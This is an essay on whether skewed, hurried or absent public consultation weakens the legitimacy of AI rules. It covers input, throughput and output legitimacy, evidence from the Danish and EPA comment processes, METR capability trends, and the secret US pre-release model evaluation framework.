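Campaigners for wider consultation usually expect it to produce better rules. Many also think that a rule made without it has less authority over the people it affects, however sensible the rule is. Some groups with this view boycotted Canada's AI consultation because they feared their replies would make a finished decision look legitimate.

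"Legitimacy" has two meanings in this debate, as Schmidt (2019) explains in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* Some scholars treat it as a standard and ask whether a government meets the conditions a democracy should. Others treat it as a fact about public opinion and use polls and votes to find out whether people accept their government's decisions. A rule can pass one test and fail the other, since voters might accept a rule that lobbyists wrote in secret or distrust one that officials made with great care.

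Scharpf (2003) argues in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that legitimacy makes people feel obliged to follow a policy against their interests, even when they could easily get away with ignoring it. An AI company that finds a dangerous flaw in its own model may be the only one that knows about it, so a regulator depends partly on the company's willingness to report it. Scharpf adds that a policy needs more justification when it threatens more important interests, such as liberty or property. On this reasoning, a standard file format for AI safety reports needs very little justification, while a rule on how police may use facial recognition needs a lot.

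### Three sources of legitimacy

Scharpf finds two sources of legitimacy in modern democracies. Input legitimacy comes from a government that responds to what people want, or "government by the people". Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve people's common problems, or "government for the people". *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on how efficiently, accountably and transparently officials run the process in between, and how open it is to the groups that want to take part.

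A consultation can go wrong in different ways on each count.

| Consultation | Whose views go in (input) | How fair the process is (throughput) | How good the results are (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | People with little spare time drop out | Everyone has the same deadline but not the same capacity to meet it | Mistakes may survive that a careful reader would have caught |
| Closed | Only the people officials invite | Depends on who chooses the guests and whether anyone publishes what they say | Can be good if the guests are able to correct one another |
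| Industry-heavy | Officials hear companies' wishes in far more detail than anyone else's | Can be fair if other groups had a real chance to reply | Officials learn what compliance costs but less about who gets hurt |

Schmidt argues that good results can make up for weak participation, and that strong participation can make people accept a policy that works badly. In her view, a good process cannot make up for a lack of either, but a bad one can discredit both. In 1999 the European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting, and Schmidt says the scandal obscured its real achievements, such as its work on enlarging the Union. Scharpf, by contrast, holds that strength in one of these areas never fully makes up for weakness in another.

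Scholars also disagree about whether consultation counts as input, process or output. Schmidt mostly treats it as part of the process, but allows that a group speaking for its members may be providing input, and that its advice becomes output if officials adopt it. If consultation is only part of the process, even perfectly balanced consultation would give an unpopular or harmful AI rule little legitimacy.

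### How skew could do damage

Suppose a government consults for two weeks on software that screens job applicants, and hears from 40 companies that sell it but from no applicants. Even if the companies are honest and officials think hard about applicants' interests, the people the software rejects have had no part in making the rule. Someone who believes that people affected by a rule should have a say in it would consider this wrong, whatever the final rule contains.

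Officials also do damage when they cite a consultation as evidence of consent. In 2015 the EPA wrote in its final rule on federally protected waters that a substantial majority of more than one million comments supported it, and its head, Gina McCarthy, told Congress that the figure was 87.1%. But a mass campaign by environmental groups had produced most of the comments, so the figure did not show that most Americans wanted the rule. After an industry-heavy consultation, an official could make the same mistake by announcing that "stakeholders broadly welcomed" a light-touch approach to AI.

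People who notice that a consultation is skewed may also lose trust in the government. Surveys show plenty of distrust, but they do not show that skewed consultations cause it. In a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, cited by Aaronson and Moreno, the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute found that people would prefer AI developers to regulate the technology. But when asked whether they trusted technology companies to regulate themselves, only 21% said yes. Perhaps people want experts to write the rules and someone else to oversee them. Neither answer indicates that people would trust a rule more after a balanced consultation.

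On average across OECD countries, 39% of people have high or moderately high trust in their national government. The OECD also found that people expect little from consultations, perhaps because they have little trust in the government that runs them. Aaronson and Moreno believe that the AI consultations they studied are unlikely to build trust. This is plausible, but they looked at how governments ran the consultations and did not measure trust before and after.

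### The replies

One answer is no, because voters have already given the government its authority. Scharpf regards elections as the main way all democracies keep their rulers working for the common interest. Australia's Parliament passed its minimum age for social media after a one-day call for submissions, but voters can remove the members who supported it. On this view, a consultation is optional, and a skewed one does not make a law passed by an elected parliament less legitimate.

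This reply is strongest for laws and weaker for the detailed rules that officials write afterwards, since no election is decided by how many days an AI developer has to report an accident. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, recall Scharpf's point that every advanced democracy delegates power in areas such as central banking, criminal prosecution and technical administration. Scharpf explains that voters can accept this because legislation usually defines an independent body's purpose and powers, and a later parliament can overrule or abolish it. The European AI Office, for instance, organised the code of practice for AI models under a law that elected politicians had passed. An agency that makes AI policy without such a law can't draw on the authority of elected politicians in the same way.

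Another reply is that a consultation collects information and isn't a vote, which matches how American law treats comments. If so, missing comments matter only when they would have contained something officials needed to know. But critics can then fairly judge a consultation by whether officials learn from it and use what they learn.

Governments may not use much of the input they receive in consultations. In *Repressive Tolerance of Organised Interests*, Pedersen examined 184 reports in which Danish ministries told parliament how they had dealt with comments on draft laws in 2013 and 2014. Pedersen scored each reply as −1 if the ministry rejected the comment, 0 if it agreed but changed nothing, and 1 if it changed the bill, then averaged the scores for each report. Of the 180 reports that discussed substantive comments, 149 had an average below zero and only 21 had one above it. Most of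 the changes ministries made were technical clarifications.

Pedersen had expected Denmark to do better than most countries, because it consults on almost every bill and has a long tradition of doing so. The result does not prove that ministries ignored good advice, since many of the rejected comments may have deserved rejection. An earlier Danish study was also more favourable, finding that 47% of responses won at least part of what the groups had asked for. Pedersen, who had worked for a business confederation that collaborated on the study, argues that the earlier study's categories were too generous. Even so, officials who defend a skewed consultation as a source of information should be able to show what they learned from it.

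Defenders also observe, correctly, that the people who respond to an open call are never a representative sample of the public. Only randomly selected panels come close. But critics of participation bias can make the much more modest demand that every group with a lot to lose have at least one competent voice in the process. A single union or patients' association may meet that standard, however many companies reply.

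Companies know things about AI that regulators don't, so officials have reason to listen to them closely. But, as with the EU's code of practice, officials also need someone independent to check what companies say. Scharpf's account of output legitimacy supports both points because it requires governments to solve problems effectively and to protect policy from special interests.

### What evidence can and cannot settle

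If researchers could rerun a skewed consultation with everyone affected taking part, and it produced exactly the same rule, someone who cares only about results would conclude that the skew did no harm, but anyone who believes people have a right to be heard would still object to it. Further research could not settle their disagreement, because they would agree on all the facts.

| Claim | What it rests on | What evidence can add |
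|---|---|---|
| Skewed consultation produces worse rules | Evidence | Some industry-only consultations led to weaker rules, but weaker isn't always worse |
| It lowers public trust | Evidence | Trust is low, but surveys have not isolated consultation as a cause |
| Companies hold knowledge that regulators need | Evidence | Strong for the cost of compliance, weaker for harm to other people |
| People have a right to be heard even if it changes nothing | A view of democracy | Who was missing, and why |
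| Winning an election is authority enough | A view of democracy | Whether voters and parliament could realistically undo the rule |

People often switch between these kinds of claim without noticing. A campaigner who believes in a right to be heard may say that officials would have written a better rule if they had listened, but be unable to name the improvement. A minister may defend a hurried consultation as an efficient way to collect facts, then present the replies as evidence of public support.

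### Is AI moving too fast for long consultations?

The argument from speed is that a long consultation leaves an AI rule out of date before it takes effect. AI is certainly changing quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, judged by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are largely about software. If the trend holds, it will grow over $d$ days by a factor of about

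$$2^{d/110}$$

since 3.6 months is roughly 110 days. It would grow by about 21% during a 30-day consultation, 46% during a 60-day one and 70% during the European Commission's standard 12 weeks.

A regulator could reasonably worry about a 70% change, but consultation is usually a small part of the time it takes to make a rule. Over the 1,000 days or more that an average EPA rule takes, the length would double nine times, to more than 500 times where it started. Extending the call for comments from 30 days to 60 would add 3% to those 1,000 days. Canadian officials took about eight months from opening the survey to publishing the strategy, and the public had one of those months to respond. A government that wants faster AI rules would probably save more time on drafting and internal approval than on the comment period.

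METR's measure also tracks what models can do, not whether a rule still works. A rule that lists dangerous abilities or sets a numerical limit may go out of date in months. A duty to test each new model before release and report the results can last much longer, because the tests can change without rewriting the rule. Careful wording may therefore do more than a short consultation deadline to keep a rule from going out of date.

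The faster AI changes, the sooner officials' knowledge goes out of date and the more they depend on the companies with the newest models. Shortening consultations to keep up would exclude some of the people who could check what those companies tell them.

Schmidt accepts that the parts of a good process can conflict, and that more openness may make it less efficient. But efficiency doesn't guarantee a good result, since a quick process may produce a policy that fails and a slow, badly run one sometimes produces a policy that works. One proposal for speeding up regulation is for Congress to exempt the regulators of AI models from some procedural laws so that they can keep pace with the technology. That would remove a protection for everyone to solve a problem that may affect only some rules.

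There are at least three ways to keep a consultation without adding much delay, and each has a cost.

Early consultation uses time that officials would spend on research anyway, and it reaches them before they have committed to a position. Danish ministries consult on finished drafts, which may be one reason why most of the changes they accept are technical. But early consultation gives people no text to comment on, and on its own it could favour companies, which are usually already in touch with officials at that stage.

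In a staged consultation, the government might allow 60 days for the main questions, such as which AI systems to cover and what companies must prove, and then two or three weeks for each technical part as it becomes ready. People with little time could answer only the call that matters most to them. But each extra stage adds work, as it did for people commenting on the EU's code of practice, and an organisation with one policy officer may run out of time before the stage where officials settle the details.

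Under later review, the rule takes effect at once, the government collects comments on how it works, and officials revise it after a year or two. American agencies can already do this by issuing an interim final rule when they have good cause to skip the usual procedure. Later review suits numerical limits, which will need updating anyway. It suits basic questions much less well, such as whether police should use a system at all, because by the time of the review they will have bought it and trained people to use it.

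An expiry date makes later review harder to forget, since officials must act to keep the rule in force. It also gives companies that dislike the rule a reason to drag out the review until the rule lapses. For AI, it may work best to combine an early open call on the main questions, a quick decision on the details, and a fixed date for reviewing those details using evidence of what happened.

### When there is no consultation

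The United States' framework for testing AI models is a different case because the government has kept its text from the public. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), directs agencies to protect federal systems from AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security. The order also calls for a framework for the government to review the most advanced models before their release.

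*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials had 60 days to write the framework. On 4 August they reviewed a draft in Washington with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House had no plans to show it to anyone else. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out a mandatory licence for new models.

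Secrecy also affects companies. People in the industry told Semafor that firms that were not at the briefing may decline to join the framework because they know too little about it (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). Officials told the firms at the briefing that the administration planned a public event to promote the framework.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group complains that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts, which companies may release their products. The government responded in September with 132 pages of records. The group showed them to the AI researcher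 and commentator Gary Marcus, who reported that they revealed very little (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

On 30 October the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for itself and three other agencies, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in reply to a narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement with the group in September. The government's index of the records gives some idea of what they are, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

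| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| A May draft of an executive order, which discusses legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations, legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which partners may use a model before its release | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

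The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. A published list of tests could help a company prepare its model to pass them or show an attacker which dangers the government had missed. The partner lists draw on companies' confidential customer records. The president was also elected, and the scheme is voluntary.

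The framework is labeled voluntary, but developers may not feel free to refuse a review after what happened to Anthropic. In June the government had effectively taken two of the company's models off the market by applying export controls, and it worked with the company on security before they returned. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Cato Institute (2026), a free-market think tank that would normally disagree with this progressive group about regulation, objects that secret testing rules are contrary to the rule of law.

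By Scharpf's reasoning, the framework needs a strong justification because it may decide which companies can sell a powerful technology and who gets it first. The input came from a group of companies, with no sign in the reporting of an open call for comment. Outsiders can't judge the process because they don't know the criteria, so they can't tell whether officials treat two developers alike. They can't easily judge the results either. In June the administration had told the federal AI testing unit to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

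A skewed public consultation still leaves a record. Researchers could see who had answered the call on AI agent security and what they wanted. Nobody can do this for the testing framework, because it had no consultation. The one advantage of having no consultation is that officials can't present lopsided replies as public consent.

The 60-day limit left time for a consultation. The White House could have opened a 30-day call for comments on 3 June, closed it on 3 July, and still had four weeks to finish the text. Officials could have kept the tests secret and still asked which models the framework should cover, how a company could challenge a decision, and what the government should tell the public after each review.
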